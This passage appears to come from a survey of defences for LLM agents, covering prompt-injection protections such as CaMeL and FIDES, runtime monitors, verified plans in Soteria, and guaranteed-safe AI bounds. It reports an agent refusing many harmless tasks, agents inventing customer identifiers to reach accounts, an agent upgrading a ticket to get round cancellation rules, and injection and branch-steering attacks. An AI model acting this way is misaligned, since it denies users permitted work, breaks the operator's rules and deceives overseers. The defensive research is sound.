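The strongest property, which security researchers call noninterference, is that untrusted data never affects the agent's actions. If d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the shop's data that differ only in their untrusted parts, and A(d) is the sequence of actions the agent takes on data d, noninterference requires A(d₁) = A(d₂). It would rule out the instruction "if Bob's note mentions a deadline, send the report today", because the note would affect what the agent does. Control-flow integrity allows that instruction, since the manager's request already contains both outcomes.

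Both properties depend on the interpreter correctly tracking which data influences each value. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a criticism from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some of this influence. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" if the note mentions a deadline. If the note doesn't mention one, the interpreter skips the change, and `urgent` may keep its trusted label even though its value depends on the note.

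### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before the agent has read anything. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which instead lets the planning model choose one action at a time, like an ordinary agent. The harness keeps a label that records whether the conversation so far is trusted. When a tool returns something that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It hides only what it must, so the model might see a payment's date and amount but not the description the payer wrote.

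The planning model can pass a variable to a tool or to a quarantined model without seeing its contents. It can also read the contents, but the conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from that point on.

Sometimes the planning model needs only a small piece of information. If the manager asks the agent to add a meeting to her calendar when a supplier's email requests one, FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no and show the planning model only that answer. That answer carries one bit of information, while a choice among eight options carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The supplier could still cause an unwanted meeting, but one bit is too little to describe a refund. FIDES records the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source but reject free text.

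Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of steps, secret data never flows directly into a place the policy treats as public. The proof doesn't cover what someone can infer from which steps the agent took. For example, suppose the agent writes "refund approved" to most customers and "under review" to those on a secret fraud list. Neither message contains the list, but a customer who gets the second one learns something about it. Preventing such inferences would mean blocking almost every public action after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

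In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how much the protections reduced performance on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and no attacks. They compared an unprotected agent with two alternatives, the same agent under policy checks and FIDES under the same checks.

| Tasks completed | Unprotected | Policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
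|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, except on travel tasks. The travel policy allowed many tools to run on untrusted data as long as no secret leaked, so the checks didn't reduce the plain agent's performance. GPT-4o, meanwhile, often mishandled FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

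After Costa and colleagues corrected the benchmark's misjudged cases by hand, the count was 152 successful attacks against the unprotected agent and none against an agent with policy checks. FIDES without the checks let 21 attacks through, because the planning model could read a variable's contents and then act on them. The result with policy checks shows that they work when the labels are right. The researchers had marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use, but an organization labelling its own data wouldn't have a list of the fields attackers would use.

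*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran CaMeL and found that it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The SecureClaw system let four attacks through and completed 59 tasks. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their setup and had an interest in the comparison, so the 30% may understate what CaMeL can do.

Results with newer models are better. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents under a coordinator and ran the tasks with and without CaMeL in each agent.

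| Model | Tasks completed, without → with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% → 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% → 53.6% | 1.5% → 0.0% |

Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a known security test. On the 45 tasks left after excluding refusals, CaMeL lowered its completion rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Better models seem to write programs that anticipate more of what might happen. But the pattern isn't uniform, since on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 5 points and Claude Fable 5's by about 21. All these runs used CaMeL without data policies, and adding policies could only block more calls.

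GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attempted attacks without CaMeL, but those attempts used known attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapted to their targets have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. A score of zero on one test can also mislead. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a defence that only strengthened the agent's prompt let no attacks through on the researchers' own test, but 1.9% succeeded on AgentDojo. CaMeL lost 13 points, but its guarantee applies even to text that nobody has tried yet, provided that its assumptions hold.

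### Several agents together

The few attacks in the table that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. Suppose one of the shop's agents reads files, another sends email, and a coordinator assigns tasks to both. If the coordinator's program pastes the text of Bob's note into its request to the email agent, that agent treats the whole request as coming from its user. Each agent still plans only from input it treats as trusted, but Bob's untrusted note can now influence the email agent's plan.

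Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if it has at least one untrusted source and agents can pass on what their tools return. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never receives the variables' contents. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version. The completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 38.1% to 24.7% for GPT-4.1, but by only one percentage point for Claude Fable 5.

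### Agents that use a screen

An agent that works through a screen normally looks at it before every click, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that many screens are predictable enough to plan for in advance. A planning model writes a program with many branches, such as "if a login page is open, log in, otherwise continue". A quarantined vision model then examines the screen and reports which condition is true. The average program contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

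On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, a small open-source agent completed 24.4% of tasks without protection. The protected version completed 22.0% on the first attempt, and 29.0% when a task counted as done if any of up to three attempts succeeded. A user benefits from the extra attempts only if there is a way to identify which one succeeded.

Larger models lost more performance. Of the 109 automatically graded tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without protection, the protected version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES, with similar success rates. Their version of CaMeL used roughly twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while their version of FIDES used about 30 times as many because it resends the full history to the planning model at every step.

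Browser tasks that don't depend on what other people have written are much easier to protect. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, an agent on top of FIDES, and tested it on WASP, where agents post comments or upvote posts on copies of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. With every model, PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent, since the attackers' text never reached its planner to confuse it.

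### False data and hidden data

These protections do not ensure that the data is true. If somebody changes the address in Bob's note to that of another employee who is allowed to read the report, the labels will still permit the agent to send it, and it will go to the wrong person. An email can also distort the quarantined model's summary of it, and the agent will then send on the distorted summary.

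When a plan has branches, false data can determine which one the agent follows, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They consider it especially serious for agents that use a screen, because a policy can't easily separate harmless clicks from harmful ones. They tried checking the vision model's report against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm it. Attacks still got past both checks, and stricter versions interfered with ordinary work.

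Hiding untrusted text can also lead to worse decisions when nobody is attacking. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious payment. FIDES hid the payment descriptions, so the model judged by the amounts alone, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success. In the maintenance tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an agent sometimes couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones. The coordinator's program, written before the answer arrived, continued as though it had received the data it requested.

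The guarantee also assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy and that the labels are correct. If the shop labels all staff files as trusted and Bob pastes a customer's email into one, FIDES will show that email to the planning model.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some requests can't be completed by any fixed plan. Costa and colleagues define S(d) as the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data is d. They call the task data-independent if a single sequence belongs to S(d) for every possible d. "Send the report to the address in Bob's note" is data-independent because the same steps work whatever the address is. No fixed plan works for "Follow the instructions in Bob's note", because the note could contain any instruction.

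By their classification, about a fifth of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on data in this way. The share is 5% for workspace tasks but 44% for banking, where users often ask the agent to follow instructions in a file. Most of the failures they examined in FIDES were of this kind, and they regard these failures as intended because the policy can't distinguish a real bill from an attacker's. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper in which 11 researchers take the same view. Their designs deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks", and they present this as a reasonable trade-off for security.

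The agent needs a person's help to complete such a task. The manager can approve each blocked call, or she can endorse the note, which relabels it as trusted. If the note lists ten jobs, endorsing it takes one decision instead of ten. But she then has to notice anything harmful in the note before the planning model sees it, because the policy will no longer treat its contents as untrusted.

She could also declassify a secret, which means allowing more people to see it. Kolluri and colleagues left this option out of PRUDENTIA, arguing that whether to share something depends on the situation, so a person should approve each disclosure.

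Kolluri and colleagues also dispute the usual way of measuring how much protection hinders an agent. Published comparisons give the protected agent no human help, but score the unprotected one as if someone had approved all its consequential actions. They instead count the tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals. With o3-mini on AgentDojo and no approvals (k = 0), the plain agent completed 24.3% of tasks, because it needed approval for every consequential action. Adding labels and policy checks raised this to 35.5%, while FIDES completed 50.1% and PRUDENTIA 59.1%. PRUDENTIA does better because its planning model knows the policies and has to justify opening a variable.

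With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals (19 against 37 across all completed tasks).

This comparison is fair for a shop that would otherwise approve every refund and email by hand. But many people don't review every action, and for those who already let an agent act without asking, the protection saves no approvals and the agent still completes fewer tasks. The count also assumes that people approve the right calls. Fewer requests should make that easier, since testers in Anthropic's study quickly stopped noticing dangerous commands, but Kolluri and colleagues simulated the approvals instead of testing this with real people.

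## Checking whole plans, and whether the task still gets done

After a monitor stops a bad refund, the agent still has to find a permitted way to help the customer. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report in *The Verifier Tax* that agents rarely manage this. They used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which agents use an airline's or a shop's tools, and had a checker review each action before it ran. The checker stopped up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without breaking a rule.

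The name "verifier tax" suggests that checking actions costs useful work. It can, but the τ-bench figures are poor evidence of it.

### The safe success rate

For n tasks, let sᵢ be 1 if the agent reached the right final state in task i and 0 if it didn't. Let vᵢ be 1 if it broke a rule anywhere along the way and 0 otherwise. The safe success rate is

SSR = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(1 − vᵢ),

so a task counts only if the agent finished it and broke no rule.

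Suppose the shop runs the same 100 tasks with and without a monitor.

| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no rule broken | 50 | 46 |
| Completed, rule broken | 30 | 0 |
| Not completed | 20 | 54 |

The monitor blocks the violation in all 30 of the rule-breaking tasks. In 6 of them the agent finds a permitted way to finish, and in 24 it gives up. But some of the monitor's rules are stricter than the manager intended, and they also stop 10 of the 50 tasks that the agent would have completed without breaking a rule. The SSR is therefore (50 − 10 + 6)/100 = 46%, down from 50%. The total number of tasks completed, with or without a violation, falls from 80 to 46.

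If u is the share of tasks that the agent would have completed by breaking a rule, r the share of those it rescues after a block, and w the share of all tasks that the monitor spoils by mistake, the change in the SSR is

ur − w = 0.30 × 0.20 − 0.10 = −0.04.

If the agent recovered from a third of its blocks, the shop would break even. A monitor that never interrupts proper work can't lower the SSR unless its checks use up the agent's time or allowed steps, because the tasks it stops would have scored zero anyway.

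A refund sent to a stranger and a polite refusal both score zero on the SSR. The manager may well prefer the monitored agent, despite its lower SSR, because it broke no rules. She also needs to see the number of violations.

### What happened on τ-bench

Sah and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three set-ups, for 2,970 conversations in total, with another model playing the customer. In the plain set-up, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model also wrote a short plan at each turn and checked its own proposed action. Only one of these two set-ups included the company's policy rules in the checker's prompt.

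The checker was a language model, and its verdicts were not backed by proof. When it rejected an action, the agent got the reason and could revise. After three rejections in a row, which happened in only 28 conversations, the harness carried out the last proposal anyway, so the checker could not block the agent indefinitely.

| Share of tasks completed | Plain agent: all | Plain agent: safely | With policy checker: all | With policy checker: safely |
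|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero when nothing blocked the agents, and it stayed the same or rose slightly with the checker. The drawback the study did measure was extra computation. Agents with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, and part of the increase came from the planning step.

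Most of the violations came from invented identifiers. In one retail task, a customer wanted a new delivery address but was reluctant to give personal details. The plain agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the search, the agent got into an account, and the benchmark recorded a success. With GPT-OSS-20B, 93.7% of retail conversations contained a fabrication of this general kind.

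The checker was unlikely to stop such searches because it was prompted to approve every tool that looks up a customer. The 94% therefore can't refer to the violations counted in the final audit. At least about 620 of GPT-OSS-20B's 690 retail conversations with a checker still contained an invented identifier. If those were only the 6% of violations that got through, the checker must have rejected about 10,000 others, but the whole study recorded only about 2,500 rejections.

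Sah and colleagues conclude that models can recognise a violation but can't work out a compliant alternative. Their data support this only weakly. Agents failed most tasks even in conversations with no checker rejections or tool errors, where they completed 21.3%. They completed 18.7% when the checker rejected something but no tool returned an error. Tool errors lowered completion more, to 13.1% when they occurred alone and 7.7% when they occurred with rejections.

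Dantas and colleagues, who call the verifier tax the most consequential single-study finding in their survey, offer a different explanation, that agents invent credentials because the monitor has blocked the legitimate route. But the agent that invented John Doe had no monitor. Sah and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, an ordinary program that rejects any identifier the agent didn't get from an earlier tool result. FORGE's rules about where a value came from could express much the same check.

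Dantas and colleagues cite two benchmarks as partial support. On *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which covers web, mobile and robotic tasks, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while respecting every safety constraint. On *SafeMind* (2025), which covers robotic tasks, an agent designed for safety came much closer than ordinary agents to doing both. Both benchmarks suggest that an agent able to finish a task may not finish it safely. But *BeSafe-Bench* tested agents without a blocking mechanism, so it can't show how much blocking reduces task completion. *SafeMind* suggests that the gap between completion and safe completion depends on how developers build the agent.

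### Verifying a plan before it runs

Before the agent acts, Soteria, the system for which He and colleagues wrote the airline rules described earlier, gives it a checked plan for completing the task.

Each tool has a contract with a precondition that must be true before the call and a postcondition that is true after it. For a payment tool, the precondition might be that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and the postcondition that a confirmation number exists. A contract covers a single call, while the policy rules cover the order of calls and the data that passes between them.

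When a customer asks for something, a planning model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a graph of stages joined by tool calls, with conditions that determine which call comes next. For a cancellation, it might be:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, decline.

Before any tool runs, a program called Dafny tries to prove that the plan is sound. For each stage s, it uses a formula Σ(s) that describes what is known at that point from the conditions the plan has passed through and the postconditions of its earlier calls. It then checks three properties.

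- Contracts: if the plan calls tool a under condition g, then Σ(s) ∧ g must imply the tool's precondition.
- Progress: the plan must be able to reach every stage, and at each stage with conditions g₁ to gₙ, Σ(s) must imply g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, so that at least one exit is open. A plan with exits for "less than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours" would get stuck at exactly 24.
- Policy: at the end of every possible path, the record of calls must satisfy every rule.

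The cancellation plan always has an open exit, but Dafny finds a path that cancels the reservation without first confirming, as the rules require, that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. The planning model receives the error and revises the plan, up to eight times.

Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. Each sub-plan has its own contract, and the main plan uses it like a single tool. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans cut the median plan from 11 stages to 8. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed every check, compared with 38 of 60 without.

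#### Recovering after a block

The agent that carries out the plan is still a language model and may depart from the plan. A monitor therefore checks each call against the rules, much as FORGE does, and against the tool's precondition. It also checks each result against the postcondition. If a result violates the postcondition, the harness abandons the task, because the proof assumed that the tool's contract was true.

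The agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. If a reservation turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch that cancels it disappears. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for another branch instead of improvising. If Dafny couldn't verify the whole plan, Soteria uses the best partly verified version and warns the agent which rules weren't proven. The monitor still enforces those rules.

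The agent may also make calls that aren't in the plan, as long as they break no rules. Soteria has a stricter mode that permits only planned calls, but it can block harmless requests. For example, if a customer cancelling one reservation also asks about another, the strict mode blocks the lookup.

A plan can include required steps that blocking can't enforce. One rule for office tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Dafny can verify that every path through the plan includes this step. If the agent skips it anyway, a check at the end of the task will detect the omission but can't prevent it.

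#### Soteria's results

He and colleagues compared Soteria with an agent that had no guard and with three other guards (NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts). They used 164 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and 43 office tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. Each cell gives the safe success rate, in per cent, with no guard, with the best of the three other guards, and with Soteria.

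| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0 / 50.0 / 60.0 | 20.2 / 19.3 / 35.1 | 2.3 / 2.3 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0 / 36.0 / 62.0 | 34.2 / 38.6 / 45.6 | 2.3 / 0.0 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 / 26.0 / 70.0 | 31.6 / 29.8 / 56.1 | 4.7 / 2.3 / 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 / 56.0 / 88.0 | 46.5 / 38.6 / 90.4 | 11.6 / 9.3 / 18.6 |

Soteria had the highest safe success rate in all 12 combinations. In seven of them, even the best of the three other guards had a lower rate than using no guard at all, which is better evidence of a verifier tax than the τ-bench study provides. In four, the best of the three had a higher rate than no guard, so the tax isn't inevitable.

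Soteria also had no violations, but the researchers counted violations of the same rules that Soteria's monitor enforces, so this result mainly confirms that the monitor works as designed.

Most of the figures come from a single run. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three plan revisions instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8%, AgentSpec 48.0%, and the agent without a guard 35.2%. The difference between Soteria and AgentSpec could be due to chance.

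It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from verifying the plan. The researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Safe success rate | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| + verification | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| + sub-plans | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| + monitor | 60.0% | 62.0% |

Verification alone added 2 points on one model and nothing on the other, while the monitor added 10 and 24. The researchers didn't test their monitor without a plan. FORGE, which doesn't use a plan, also raised success on airline tasks by explaining why it blocked actions, so some of Soteria's gain may come from such explanations.

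Plans seem to help agents that stop too early. In one retail task, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guard found the customer, the order and the replacement product in 11 calls, then passed the case to a human instead of making the exchange. It made the expected change in only 57% of the retail tasks that called for one, but always made it when given a plan that named the change and its details.

On Toolathlon, by contrast, the same model completed 30.2% of tasks with no guard, including runs that broke rules, and 18.6% with Soteria. The share completed without breaking rules rose from 11.6% to 18.6%, while total completions fell by more than a third.

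Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation, which raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. On Toolathlon, where one plan covers the whole task, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

#### The work of writing the rules

The three sets of tasks needed 98 rules: 24 for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. A model drafted rules, and the researchers spent a few hours on each set checking the drafts and adding missing rules. They don't report what share they wrote by hand, so a shop can't estimate how much of its own policy its staff would have to formalise. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results, so the rules probably fit these tasks better than they would fit new tasks.

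A verified plan can still break the policy. In one airline case, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. Without a guard, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded one of them to business class, apparently because business tickets can be cancelled, and then cancelled both. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Their monitor would have stopped the cancellation because the agent hadn't checked whether any flights had already been flown. But their eligibility rule only requires an earlier lookup to show a business cabin, so an agent that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again and made that check could satisfy both rules.

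### Returning an answer or an abstention

Even with a good plan, an agent will sometimes have to stop without finishing. Many agents use a pattern called ReAct, in which the model alternates between a written thought and a tool call. Afoud and Wu (2026) point out in *VReAct* that such an agent has no way to decline to answer. If it makes no progress, it continues until it reaches a step or token limit, and the program that called it can't distinguish a checked answer from a plausible guess.

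The design either returns an answer that named verifiers have accepted or abstains and reports which check failed and on what evidence. It borrows software engineering's V-model, which pairs each design stage with a testing stage.

| What the agent produces | What the verifier compares |
|---|---|
| A statement of what would satisfy the request | The final answer with that statement |
| A division of the task into subtasks | The combined results with that division |
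| One tool call with its expected type of result | The actual result with the expected one |

Each verifier starts with a gate, a fixed test written in ordinary code, such as a check that a date is valid. A language model may then judge questions that code can't settle. A controller enforces every verdict and sends rejected work back to the stage that failed. Each stage allows a fixed number of rejections. This guarantees that the agent eventually finishes or abstains, whatever the model does, but Afoud and Wu claim no guarantee about its answers.

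The pilot consisted of 47 runs of one 8-billion-parameter model on five questions, each requiring four linked searches. The versions without verification hit a limit in all ten attempts and never gave an answer. The verified version without a planner answered eight times out of ten and abstained twice. Gates accounted for eight of the nine corrections and required no model calls.

The pilot left out the middle row of the table, so it didn't check plans. Adding a planner to the verified agent made it perform worse, which Afoud and Wu take as a sign that a plan without its own verifier can do harm. One question asked for the son of an Italian navigator who explored the North American coast for England (Sebastian Cabot). A gate that tests only whether an answer appears in the retrieved text could also accept the father, John Cabot. With only five questions, the results can show that the agent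 stops for a stated reason, but not how often its answers are right.

### Why plans are hard to check

A monitor follows only the run that happens, so it does little work per action, while a plan checker has to consider every run that could happen. If each tool call has three possible outcomes, a plan with 10 calls has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths, and one with 30 calls has about 200 trillion. The number of states grows in a similar way. Twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the order has shipped, give about a million combinations, and thirty give about a billion.

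Checkers avoid listing every case by treating similar cases together. Soteria combines all the paths that lead to the same stage into one formula and reduces each sub-plan to its contract. It also rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier stage. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a demanding programming task may take hundreds.

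Checking takes much less computation when developers fix the workflow in advance. AgentProof, one of the systems in the survey, checks workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. It found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows, and 55% failed a rule that requires human approval. But most agents decide their next step from what they have just read, so there is no complete graph to check beforehand.

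Several agents working at once make the problem worse. Three agents with 100 states each have up to a million joint states. If the agents remember everything they have seen but can't see one another's information, there is no general method for answering some questions about what they could bring about together.

Tools also return results that the plan doesn't cover. For example, if a lookup's contract specifies exactly one order but the lookup finds two with the same number, the proof no longer applies, and a cautious harness has to stop. Adding a branch for every such case makes the plan longer and harder to verify.

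Customers may also change their minds. Suppose the shop's agent has already sent £20 of a £40 refund when the customer asks for a replacement kettle instead. The old proof only covers the case where nobody has received anything yet, so the planner needs a new plan that starts from the partial refund. However good the planner is, the rules may not allow any way to get from there to a replacement.

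Agent-C, another system in the survey, avoids some dead ends by using a solver to restrict each tool call, as the model writes it, to versions that satisfy the rules. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. But Agent-C replaces one action at a time and doesn't repair the rest of the plan.

Dantas and colleagues suggest that models might recover badly from blocked tool calls because they saw few of them in training. A model may make more errors after a block, and each error takes it further from the kinds of conversations it was trained on. If ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps, the expected number of mistakes could then grow with T²ε instead of Tε. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, Tε is 0.2 and T²ε is 4, though the formula leaves out a constant. They present this as an untested hypothesis,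 and the small difference on τ-bench between conversations with and without rejections gives it little support.

### How certain the findings are

Dantas and colleagues rated the field's main claims with GRADE, a method from medicine. A claim starts at "high" and drops one level for each of four possible problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, settings unlike real use, and too little data. The lowest rating, "very low", means the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one.

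Seven of the nine claims got that rating, including the claims that runtime rules achieve full compliance in closed settings and that checking actions reduces safe success. The other two got "moderate". One is that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark with 16 agents and 2,000 test cases, and the other is that models write temporal logic that parses over 90% of the time. Under GRADE, observational studies normally start at "low", so these ratings are generous.

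For the verifier tax, though, the "very low" rating is misleading. It implies that there is a reduction of uncertain size, but the only study behind the rating found no reduction.

One person chose the survey's 38 studies. Three of its authors later screened the results of a repeated search and agreed well with one another, but they found 11 relevant papers that the survey had missed. Ten of these were old enough for the original search to have found.

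Its broadest conclusion is that no approach meets all five of these criteria: approving nothing that breaks a rule, covering the whole plan, coping with long tasks, using rules that mean what their writers intended, and still getting the work done. Soteria, which isn't among the 38 studies, doesn't meet all five either. It does well on the first two as long as its contracts are accurate, and it gets more customer-service work done than its rivals. But people still have to check that its rules mean the right thing, and it completed at most 18.6% of the longer office tasks.

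Systems are also hard to compare because researchers measure different things. Dantas and colleagues want every evaluation to report the share of safety requirements that the rules can express, the safe success rate, and the delay that checking adds. None of the 38 studies reports all three consistently on the same tasks.

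## Proving limits on harm in the world

The shop's monitor can prove that no customer gets a refund before passing an identity check, but the manager wants to know how much money she loses to fraudsters. A fraudster with a stolen password may pass the check and get a refund without breaking any rule. To prove a limit on how often this happens, somebody has to describe how fraudsters behave and how often the check fails, and both are facts about the world outside the harness.

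*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee about its effects on the world. The guarantee needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings, a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which checks the system against both and produces a proof or a bound that others can audit.

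### From a world model to a bound

Suppose the manager specifies that fewer than one refund request in 1,000 may end with money going to an impostor. In her world model, impostors make between 0.5% and 2% of requests, and the identity check wrongly passes between 1% and 4% of those requests. The verifier takes the worst combination, 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008, so at most 0.08% of requests end with an impostor being paid. This is below the 0.1% limit, so the agent meets the specification.

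The ranges are there because nobody may know how likely 2% is compared with 0.5%. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle this kind of ignorance, called Knightian uncertainty, as well as ordinary probabilities. If M is the set of models that the ranges allow, π is the agent's way of choosing actions and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a violation, the verifier has to establish, in simplified form, that

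max_{m∈M} P(violation | π, m) ≤ δ.

The agent can remain a black box. The verifier may examine it before release or check each output as it arrives.

If impostors make 5% of requests during a sale, the true rate could reach 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2%, and the certificate no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an agent that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1%, the guaranteed probability is 37% for 1,000 steps and 95% for 50. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. They also want a program to watch for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup to take over if it is, because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't be switched off without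 a replacement.

### Levels of assurance

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. This table shows the two ends of each scale and one level in between.

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
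| Specification (0–7) | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

A Level 1 world model is a trained simulator that nobody can read, while a Level 4 world model is a formally verified simplification of the laws of physics. A Level 2 specification consists of written principles that a language model interprets. A verifier that uses ordinary tests is at Level 1 or 2, and one that searches automatically for failures is at Levels 3 to 5. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only verifier Levels 8 to 10 strong guarantees. At Level 8, the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has left unchecked.

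By these definitions, the proof of the refund cap has a Level 10 verifier and a Level 3 specification, and it needs hardly any world model because it covers only what the harness does. The bound on impostors needs a much better world model. A high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on another. For example, if the world model is a simulator that nobody can read, even a flawless proof guarantees something only about the simulator.

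The paper's eight examples vary greatly in ambition. In one, an AI system translates a program from C to Rust, and the world model covers little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. In another, a "climate agent" proposes ways to stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems. This task requires a model of the climate and of everything that depends on it.

### What testing alone can support

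Testing doesn't require a world model. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 test runs without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but only for tasks drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The evidence for that bound is weak, because a car with exactly that rate would have a clean record 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the record supports only a rate below three in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the inference fails if people start driving more aggressively around autonomous cars.

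Engineers can support stronger claims with the same tests if they understand how a system's parts combine. Suppose the shop adds a second identity check, and each check misses at most one impostor in 1,000. If the misses are independent, at most one impostor in a million gets past both checks. Supporting that claim directly would take three million impostor tests without a miss, while testing the checks separately takes about 6,000 in total. But a fraudster who has stolen the customer's phone may pass both, so the shop also needs evidence that the misses are independent.

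Tests also can't rule out that a system recognises them and behaves differently, and conditions change over long periods. Dalrymple and colleagues give these limits as their main reason for wanting a world model. They compare AI to bridges. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. They credit a deeper theory of engineering for the drop, though better materials and inspections may also have helped.

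### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, had published a much more ambitious plan by December 2022. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* separates jobs that a single trained model normally does together. One part learns how the world works and what people want, another plans, and a third acts in real time.

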